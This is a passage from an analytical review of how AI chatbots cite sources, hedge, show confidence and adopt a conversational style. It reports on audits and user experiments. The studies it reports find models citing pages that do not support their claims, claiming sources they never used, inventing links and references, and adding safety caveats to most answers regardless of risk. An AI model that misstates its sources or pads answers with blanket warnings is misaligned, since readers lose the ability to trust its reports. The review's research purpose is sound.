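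Their own experiment instead added irrelevant text to documents. They had Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from sources, answer real questions from Google users. They then took short phrases for which the model had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted them into other documents, and asked the questions again. A bare phrase is not evidence, so a model that cites the altered document is probably just matching words. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant document that the model had not cited before, and 55% when it was one that the model had cited for something else.

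Wallat and colleagues write in their abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. But this figure comes from a test designed to induce unfaithful citations, so it doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary answers. Some of the relevant documents may also have supported the statement before the researchers altered them. The experiment does show that the model tested could cite a page because the page contained the right words.

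On a disputed medical question, a program that looks for a page agreeing with the answer may well find one even if most pages disagree. A reader who opens the link will find real support for the claim but won't know that the opposing pages exist. This doesn't matter for a settled fact such as the capital of Germany.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, carried out the first audit of this kind and defined its two main measures:

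- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims.

A citation that supports just part of a claim counts towards precision only if the claim's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

Suppose a chatbot gives a longer answer about hard-boiled eggs, with five claims and links to five pages, A to E.

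| Claim | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Claim supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-boiled eggs keep for a week in the fridge. | A, B | A agrees; B is a recipe that doesn't mention storage | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| They keep best in their shells. | A | A agrees | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Throw them away after two hours at room temperature. | C | C is about raw chicken | No | 0 of 1 |
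| Iced water stops them cooking and makes them easier to peel. | D, E | D covers the cooking, E the peeling | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Freezing makes the whites rubbery. | None | – | No | – |

Three of the five claims have full support, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so citation precision is about 67%.

A system can easily do well on one measure at the expense of the other. Attaching every page it found to every sentence would give it high recall but very low precision. If it cited a source for only one safe sentence, its precision would be perfect, but readers would have no way to check the rest. Neither measure shows whether the answer is true. The advice about room temperature and freezing is sound, although the chatbot gave no support for it, and a false claim gets full marks if the cited page makes the same mistake.

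Liu and colleagues had people judge the answers of four AI search engines to 1,450 questions. Average precision was 74.5% and average recall 51.5%.

### What recent audits found

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search and deep-research systems on 303 questions in August 2025. About half were debate questions, and the rest came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The paper's "citation accuracy" is close to citation precision. It also measured how many relevant statements had no support in any source the system listed, including sources it didn't cite for that statement.

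| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

One company's model ranked first or last for citation accuracy, depending on whether it did a quick search or a long investigation, so the brand name is a poor guide to how accurate the citations are.

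These figures are rough. A language model made about 80,000 judgements of whether a page supported a statement, and in a check of 100, they agreed only moderately with people's judgements (a correlation of 0.62). Gemini's accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text. Perplexity's two figures are also hard to reconcile: the paper reports that more than half of its citations support their statements, but that almost none of its relevant statements have any support. I would not rely on the exact order in the middle of the table, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too wide to dismiss.

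Journalists at the public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of four assistants gave in May and June 2025, and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of them. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Subtracting these rates from 100% doesn't give citation precision, because a sourcing problem could also mean that an answer had no sources at all. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as "according to CBC News" in an answer without a single CBC link. The journalists had asked each assistant to use their own organisation's reporting where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini only said it was doing so. The problem might be less common without that request.

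AI search tools can also fail to identify a source when the user supplies its exact words. For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight of these tools in February 2025. They gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts that led to the article within the first three results of a Google search, but the tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to error pages. This task was harder and less typical than answering a question with sources, so the error rates probably overstate what most users encounter.

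In Rao and colleagues' tests, between 5% and 18% of links were dead, and between 3% and 13% had probably never existed. (Their abstract reports 53,090 links for the ten systems, but the separate counts add up to 23,269.) The two deep-research tools invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems, but nearly three quarters of the deep-research links came from Gemini, which invented 13.3%. OpenAI's tool invented only 3.5%, less than most of the simpler systems, so deep research doesn't have to produce more invented links.

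The audits give little reason to treat a long list of sources as a sign of thorough research. Rao and colleagues also asked three newer models expert-written questions from 32 fields. GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, but GPT-5.1's links were twice as likely to be dead (8.5% against 4.2%). In the DeepTRACE audit, YouChat's deep-research tool listed 57 sources per answer and never cited two thirds of them. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but used only three. The others included an article about first-class train seats and one from 2012 about a mumps outbreak. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

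### Have search-connected models improved?

Citations have probably improved, but few researchers have repeated the same test. The clearest comparison is between a BBC study published in February 2025 and the BBC's part of the later broadcasters' study, which was similar. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Those problems include factual errors and missing context as well as bad sourcing, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better citations.

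Citation precision may have improved since 2023, even though Liu and colleagues measured 74.5% that year and DeepTRACE later reported 31 to 79%. The two audits used different questions, and the later ones may have been harder. Liu and colleagues also used human judges, while DeepTRACE used a language model.

There is better evidence that the typical failure has changed, from inventing sources to citing real ones that don't fully support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tests AI systems on unsolved biomedical questions. Two of the three models in its citation audit, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, cited almost only papers that exist; the third, GLM-5.1, often invented identifiers for clinical trials. Of the 4,649 real citations from all three, 37% supported the claim, 47% supported part of it, and 16% pointed to the wrong paper (11% with a different AI judge). Whether an answer cited a wrong paper had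 no detectable connection with how well the rest of it was supported, so a reader who catches one bad citation may learn little about the others.

Dead and invented links are also the easiest failure to fix, because a program can test whether an address works. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for this, fewer than 1% of the links in the models' final answers were confirmed dead. Checking automatically whether a page supports a sentence is much harder. The commercial systems in these audits date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones, which may do better.

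### Invented references in print

A bad reference in a chat misleads at most one reader, but if that reader copies it into a paper or legal brief, it can mislead many others, who will not know it came from a chatbot.

Two large studies have tried to count invented references in scientific papers, and *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares them. Topaz and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that 2,810 biomedical papers contained 4,046 fabricated references. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Authors could garble or invent references before chatbots existed, so the 2023 cases may all have had other causes, but the rate has since risen tenfold. The other study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), estimates that about 147,000 invented references appeared in 2025 across four large collections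 of papers. This is far higher than the count in *The Lancet*, but it is an estimate rather than a count of confirmed cases, and it covers different papers.

Specialists in language models make the same mistake. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) searched the papers from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one reference to a work that does not exist, and half of these were from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted only references that could be shown to be invented, and found 3 in the 2025 proceedings of one computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The numbers are small, but reviewers had approved these papers, and evidently no one had looked up every reference.

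An invented reference is harder to recognise once it is in print. Someone who searches for the title may find a real paper that cites it, which looks like confirmation. A chatbot with web search could find the same paper and repeat the reference, with a working link to a page where it appears.

Companies that advise others on AI can also publish AI errors. In *A major KPMG report on AI*, published by the technology site TechRadar in June 2026, Hale (2026) reported that a report on AI by the consulting firm KPMG was full of AI hallucinations. KPMG had helped to run the survey of employees who relied on AI output without verifying it. The article also included a warning from GPTZero about the rise of invented citations. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

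In law, the best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a US court penalised a New York lawyer for submitting a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. AI hallucinations have also affected large firms. In April 2026, *The New York Times* reported on one involving Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the city's most prominent law firms. Lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases their opponents cite, so invented ones are more likely to be discovered in court than in a consultant's report or a private chat. The number of known court cases therefore depends on both how often lawyers filed invented citations and how often someone checked them.

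## Do hedges, confidence labels and disclaimers make people more careful?

Hedges take no extra effort to use because the doubt is in the sentence itself, while citations help readers catch errors only if they open the links, which few people do. In experiments, people respond to expressions of doubt, often strongly. But models leave most of their wrong answers unhedged and hedge some of their right ones, so readers who respond to hedges become more careful without getting much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

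### How often do models hedge their wrong answers?

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They asked each question in full and again with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters divided the answers between them, marked each one right or wrong, and noted whether it had a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Nobody asked the models how confident they were, so these were the hedges an ordinary user would see.

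The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong than the others (64% against 40%), but most wrong answers had no hedge. A reader who rejected every hedged answer and accepted all the others would accept 88.9% of the right answers and 75.3% of the wrong ones, a difference of about 14 percentage points.

Sadi and colleagues also report an AUROC score of 0.56. This means that a reader shown one wrong answer and one right answer, each picked at random, would identify the wrong one 56% of the time by choosing whichever sounded more doubtful and tossing a coin if they sounded the same. Tossing a coin every time would give 50%, and the reader would score 100% if the wrong answer always sounded more doubtful. The score is low mainly because in about 70% of such pairs, either both answers contain a hedge or neither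 does. Only the wrong answer has a hedge in about 22% of pairs, and only the right one in about 8%.

Hedges didn't reliably show when a model was guessing either. When a question lacked a key detail, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed which chief the user meant, and 52% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39% for complete questions. Yet they hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or the model's assumption about it.

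All five models left most of their wrong answers unhedged, from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. These rates are rough. The raters did not count milder wording such as "likely" or "generally" as a hedge. They agreed only moderately about the wording at first, but after rereading the definitions and scoring it again, they agreed on every answer that both had scored. The models were told to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging, and the study included no commercial chatbots.

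### Do different hedges mean different things?

A person who writes "possibly" usually has more doubt than one who writes "probably", and readers may expect the same of a model. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models each use a given phrase at a consistent level of confidence, even if a person would use it at a different level. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted that sentence. A model uses "I think" consistently if about the same share of new answers contradict the sentence each time it uses the phrase.

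A phrase's meaning was fairly steady within one set of questions but shifted between the 11 sets. GPT-5's actual confidence differed from the confidence a phrase normally indicated by an average of 11 percentage points on questions from the same set and 26 points on questions from a different set.

The models' confidence also differed little from one hedging phrase to another. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of this agreement came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. Readers can take a hedge from these models as a sign of some doubt, but they usually learn little from whether the model wrote "probably" or "possibly". A model that gives the same answer every time counts as confident even if the answer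 is wrong.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) found that models did not reliably choose stronger phrases for higher probabilities, even when the prompt stated the most likely value. Nine models described simulated predictions, such as the chance of a flood, by choosing from seven phrases between "exceptionally unlikely" and "virtually certain". They usually chose the same phrase when they received the same prediction again. Most were small models, though the test also included GPT-5.4.

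### How people react to expressions of doubt

People still treat these phrases as meaningful. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers introduced with different phrases.

| Words before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
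| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm completely sure it's | 92% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably received only about 25 judgements. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 92% is too large for that.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answer with the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' probabilities favoured the right one 75 to 78% of the time, but people's estimates favoured it only 59 to 60% of the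 time. The probabilities contained information about likely errors that readers could not get from the text.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models write explanations containing "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in three lengths. People were more confident in an answer when the model sounded surer, but also when the explanation was longer. Participants found long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more convincing than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more convincing than a bare statement of the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When a hedge comes with a long explanation, the hedge therefore lowers readers' confidence while the length raises it.

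Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if models hedged according to their own confidence. From their existing data, they selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability. In these cases, people's confidence was a better guide to whether the answer was right. However, people did no better when they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They could see that an answer was doubtful, but had only their own knowledge to replace it with, and most were not experts. The models are now old, and the researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models made more errors than they would have on the full question sets.

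A hedge may be more useful to people who can check other sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. In two of the groups, a random half of the answers contained a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

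People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that could be due to chance. That alone does not show that first-person hedges work better, because two effects that differ only slightly in size can fall on either side of the threshold for statistical significance.

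It is surprising that random hedges improved accuracy at all. Let *R* be the share of right answers that people accept and *W* the share of wrong ones. When the AI is right on half of a set of yes-or-no questions, a person's own accuracy is

½*R* + ½(1 − *W*) = ½ + ½(*R* − *W*).

*R* − *W* is discrimination, so accuracy can rise only if discrimination does. Random hedges cannot indicate which answers are wrong, so the participants must have found that out another way, perhaps by checking other sources when they saw a hedge. An exploratory analysis by Kim, Liao and colleagues fits this explanation. It found that accuracy rose because participants accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some.

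### Why the placement of hedges matters

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared well-placed hedges with badly placed ones. It used recordings of people telling GPT-4.1 which of 24 similar-looking puzzle pieces to place and where, without being able to see the AI's board. 210 new participants took the instruction-giver's role, read the AI's messages and decided whether to accept each move or step in. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

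| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Discrimination (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| With the description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| With the description, and hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
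| The original message and the board itself | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

For the third row, the researchers added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Participants accepted 34% of the hedged wrong moves, down from 59%, and judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board. But the researchers decided where to put the hedges by looking up which moves were wrong, which a real system cannot do.

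For the fourth row, they separately asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge if the probabilities were spread widely over the pieces. Of the moves with these hedges, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so the hedges gave participants almost no information. When a right move had a hedge, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Their results suggest this but don't establish it. Compared with descriptions alone, the falls in acceptance of right moves (p = 0.09) and in discrimination (p = 0.14) were not statistically significant, and the drop from 87% to 49% involves only 13 moves. There is better evidence that these hedges were worse than perfectly placed ones. The moves in the experiment were also unusually hard for the model, whose stated confidence was no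 better than chance at distinguishing right moves from wrong ones. On a wider set of moves, the uncertainty measure that triggered the hedges was still poor, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.66 across GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A simple formula shows how much depends on placement. Suppose that a hedge lowers acceptance of any answer by *d* points and has no effect on answers without one. If a share *w* of wrong answers and a share *r* of right answers have hedges, discrimination rises by

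*d*(*w* − *r*).

The perfectly placed hedges lowered acceptance by about 25 points and appeared on half of the wrong moves, so the formula predicts a gain of about 12 points. The actual gain over descriptions alone was 16 points. At the hedging rates in *Wrong with Confidence*, the same reader reaction would add only about 3 points (25 × 0.136). Even if readers rejected every hedged answer, the gain could not exceed 14 points. Making hedges more noticeable therefore cannot help much until models hedge in the right places.

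The precise descriptions raised discrimination by about 21 points, even though they contained no hedges and participants thought the AI sounded just as confident as before. Participants could check a description against the piece they had in mind and notice a mismatch, just as people in the Theta experiment could check the links and self-contradicting explanations.

### Confidence labels and percentages

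A confidence indicator shows doubt separately from an answer's wording, as a label, percentage or highlight. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), a team from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, tested several designs on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most participants also saw an indicator of high or low confidence, which might be a short label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent bubble, or source icons with a sentence about whether sources agreed. The confidence shown did not depend on whether the answer was right.

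Participants rated the accuracy of answers from 1 to 5. Each answer had a confidence indicator that was unrelated to whether the answer was right. Answers marked high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low-confidence 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the indicator affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

Both differences are small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, so the result reflects how little people got from the content as much as the power of the indicators. One of the wrong answers advised watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose five times too high. Even the answers marked as low-confidence scored well above the middle of the scale. Warren and colleagues asked for ratings after a single example, so the experiment does not show whether people would have acted on the answers or learned to ignore the indicator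 after seeing it fail.

Participants then learned whether the answer was right. On average, their trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference.

People disagree about what "85% confident" means. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight AI users. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer ("you double-checked, you verified"), so they didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but the differences affect how much risk people see. Someone who reads the number as the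 chance that the answer is right will see a 15% risk of error, while someone who thinks the system has verified everything will see none.

People want to know when a chatbot is unsure, but they rarely ask. In a separate survey of 1,000 US AI users by Warren and colleagues, 79% rated it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they reported checking an answer. The most common was looking the matter up online.

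### Warnings on every answer

A disclaimer has no cue validity, but it can still affect how often people check. Suppose checking takes two minutes and always exposes an error. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the time the error would waste, is more than two minutes. Someone who thinks a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time should check only when a mistake would waste more than 40 minutes. If a disclaimer persuades them that the figure is 20%, they should check whenever a mistake would waste more than 10 minutes. They will check more answers, both right and wrong, but will reject only the wrong ones. A disclaimer can therefore help people tell right answers from wrong ones if they respond by checking.

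Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer against two other designs with 400 people. Each participant answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared both good and bad advice and chose between them at random. One group saw the advice as it was. The others saw it in one of these forms:

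- with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem"
- with red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability
- without the final answer, which participants had to work out from the argument or calculation

The results for the logic questions count only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

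| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| No final answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

People followed wrong advice less often with all three designs: a disclaimer, highlighting, and no final answer. With highlighting and with no final answer, they also seemed to follow right advice less often, though those drops were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

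This is weak evidence that disclaimers work. Bo and colleagues report 36 such comparisons across the two tasks, and a few would reach that level of significance by chance. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars, possibly because a careful reader can find the flaw in a logical argument but has little in a photograph of a jar to check an estimate against. But people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people who saw the advice unchanged, so any extra care in reading did not slow them down much.

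The disclaimer may also have affected people's confidence. On the logic questions, participants overall gained more confidence after wrongly following or ignoring the advice than after making the right choice. In the disclaimer group, however, people who followed wrong advice gained less confidence than people who followed right advice.

Participants took longer to read the advice when it was highlighted, and they rated it less accurate and less helpful. Li and Aral likewise found that coloured highlighting lowered trust in Google's answers. Part of the problem may be that the colours showed how probable each word was. A word can have a low probability in a true sentence because the model could easily have phrased the sentence another way.

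Participants in this experiment saw the disclaimer only four times, but a regular chatbot user may see a similar one thousands of times. Bo and colleagues expect the effect to fade as people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary, and they suggest showing it only where errors are especially likely. The warning would then have some cue validity, but the designer would again need to know which answers are likely to be wrong.

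Models add safety warnings just as indiscriminately. Sadi and colleagues asked their five models 50 safety-related questions, such as why people should never mix bleach and ammonia. The models included a safety caveat in 91% of their answers. The rate was 94% when the user claimed to be a physician and 90% when the user claimed to be a pharmacology researcher. The caveats may have been appropriate, since all the questions involved some risk, but warnings on nine answers in ten do little to show readers which risks are serious.

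### Can a warning make people trust an answer more?

People who admit that they may be wrong can seem more honest, and the same might be true of a chatbot. Before their experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues raised the possibility that a hedge could make a system seem more transparent or more human, and so more trustworthy than it is. One person whom Warren and colleagues interviewed interpreted a low-confidence label this way, as if the company were saying "we want to let you at least know we're trying".

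Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that disclaimers increase trust for this reason. In the study, 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings to short texts about finance, medicine and AI. The texts had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. The reported figures do not test whether disclaimers increase trust, because they do not compare trust in texts with and without one. Participants instead rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and its position made no significant difference. These ratings are doubtful because texts with no disclaimer scored 3.12 out of 5 for the disclaimer's influence, almost as much as texts that had one (3.23 to 3.40).

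The evidence for the honesty effect in Todkar comes from participants' written comments. One participant wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and that this increased their confidence. These comments and the interview show that some people react this way, but not how many.

In controlled experiments by Steyvers et al.; Kim, Liao et al.; Poelitz et al.; and Warren et al., expressions of doubt lowered people's confidence in answers or their willingness to accept them. If hedges also made the systems seem more honest, that effect was too small to outweigh the doubt. The effect might still build up over weeks of use, but none of these experiments measured use over that long.

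Hedging some answers could also mislead readers by making the unhedged ones look safer, since readers may assume the chatbot would have hedged those too if there were any doubt. The evidence for this is mixed. When the puzzle-playing AI's own uncertainty determined the hedges, participants accepted 62% of the unhedged wrong moves, compared with 56% of the same moves when no moves were hedged. But with the perfectly placed hedges, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves fell from 51% to 37%. In any case, a missing hedge is little reason for reassurance. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 60% of the unhedged answers were right, compared with 56% of all the models' answers.

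## Do fluent style and visible reasoning make wrong answers more believable?

Readers respond to an answer's style even though style, unlike a hedge, doesn't indicate how likely the answer is to be right. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot errors. In two 2026 experiments, a conversational or warm manner made wrong answers more believable. The evidence on displayed reasoning is less clear. In the main experiment, people who saw a model's full reasoning accepted more right answers than those who didn't, and about as many wrong ones, although the conclusion in the paper's abstract is more negative.

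### Why wrong answers read as well as right ones

People learn to associate fluent writing with knowledge because the two often go together in human writers. Someone who doesn't understand a subject tends to write vaguely about it or get the terms wrong. Language models, however, can write fluently about anything. *New sources of inaccuracy* explains that they generate text by predicting the next likely word from patterns in their training data, which is why errors persist even when companies add filters and web search. The true and false sentences this process produces can be equally fluent.

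If every answer is fluent, fluency doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, and its effect depends on how many of the answers are right. Suppose polished prose makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer. If 80 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right, readers will accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones. If only 20 are right, they will accept two more right answers and eight more wrong ones. Their ability to tell right from wrong answers stays the same in both cases, unless the polish also makes them less alert to mistakes.

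Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, cite some evidence that fluent style makes wrong answers more believable. In research by Anderl and colleagues, information seemed more credible to people in a conversation than as static text, and they were worse at detecting inaccuracies in the conversation. In a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several thought the chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

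### A conversational manner

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), tested the effect of a conversational manner in a preregistered experiment. The Liao who co-wrote *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* with Sundar is a different person. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment for Penn State, Sundar's university, in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

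The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one question from a list, received a wrong answer, and rated the chatbot's credibility. The answers were more conversational for some participants than for others. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the claim was absurd.

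Liao and Sundar explain the effect with what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines lack human intuition and judgement. People are less inclined to apply this rule when a chatbot converses like a person. Sundar adds that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user because it addresses their particular question.

Since every answer was wrong, the experiment can't show whether the conversational style affected people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The style may have made right answers more believable by just as much. McVerry's article also gives no effect sizes, so the size of the gain in credibility is unknown.

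The researchers also varied how participants could check the answer:

- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- an optional button for checking whether evidence supported the answer
- a similar button that participants had to click before they could continue
- no way to check

Trust fell only among participants who clicked a button; the icon alone did not lower it. Those who clicked were also less likely to accept the false claims. As with disclaimers, any benefit depended on people checking.

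Nearly half of the participants checked when they had the option, whereas people clicked on a source in Google's AI Overviews in only 1% of visits. Clicking the button may have been easier than opening and reading a web page, and participants knew they were testing a product. Those who chose to click may also have been more doubtful to begin with. The required button avoids that problem because everyone in that group had to click, but McVerry does not report the results for the two buttons separately. Because the experiment used only wrong answers, it also can't show whether the tool would have reassured people about correct ones.

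### Warmth

Yazan and colleagues tested warmth with both right and wrong answers. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. The researchers used the model to write a neutral version of each answer, then to rewrite it in a warm style. The warm answers opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

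Participants who got the warm answers agreed with the chatbot more often when it was wrong. They rated the warm chatbot only modestly warmer than other participants rated the neutral one, 5.66 versus 4.78 on a seven-point scale, so people evidently found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm. The experiment used only six questions, all difficult for chatbots, so it may not show how much warmth matters for everyday questions.

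Warmth didn't seem to work by stopping people from checking answers. Participants could search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every time and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, rather than on the chatbot's style or other properties of the answer.

Checking didn't always help. People who consulted other AI sources were more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search were not. This may be partly because the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in search results as each wrong answer, so someone who searched could easily find the same mistake again. The chatbot's own links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened, even though the researchers had made sure that every link worked.

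Other studies of friendly or human-like chatbots have had mixed results. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. They also cite a study by Xiao and colleagues in which warmth made chatbots seem less risky but did not make people more willing to accept them. Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, found that human-like language did not significantly affect trust. These experiments varied different things, from personality to wording, and a chatbot can be friendly without seeming human. Even so, I would not assume that every friendly feature makes people trust an answer more.

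### Headings, lists and precise figures

There is much less evidence about formatting alone. In Fogg's survey, people mentioned the look of a website more than any other cue, but they were judging whole websites, and people don't always know what influenced them. The warm chatbot's emojis changed how its answers looked, but the wording changed too. Longer explanations also contain more content, so their effect can't be attributed to appearance.

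Li and Aral's coloured highlighting comes closer to testing appearance, because the words stayed the same. The highlighting lowered trust, but the researchers had told participants what the colours meant. The result therefore shows how people react to a confidence indicator, and we can't infer from it how they would react to a bulleted list.

To isolate the effect of formatting, researchers would need to show people the same right and wrong claims in a plain paragraph and in a list or table, and record which claims they believe in each format. None of the experiments described so far did this. Experiments in which raters choose between two answers would not be enough, since a rater may prefer the tidier answer without believing it.

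Precise figures, too, could make a wrong answer either more or less believable. Some people may take them as a sign of careful work, but readers can also check them, as they could with the population figures in Theta's answer about Brazil.

### Why a reasoning trace may not describe how the model found its answer

Many recent models write a reasoning trace, a text that works through the problem, before they answer. The trace often looks like a record of the model's thinking, including second thoughts and corrections. It can affect the answer, because the model predicts each new word from all the words before it, but it may not accurately describe what led to the answer.

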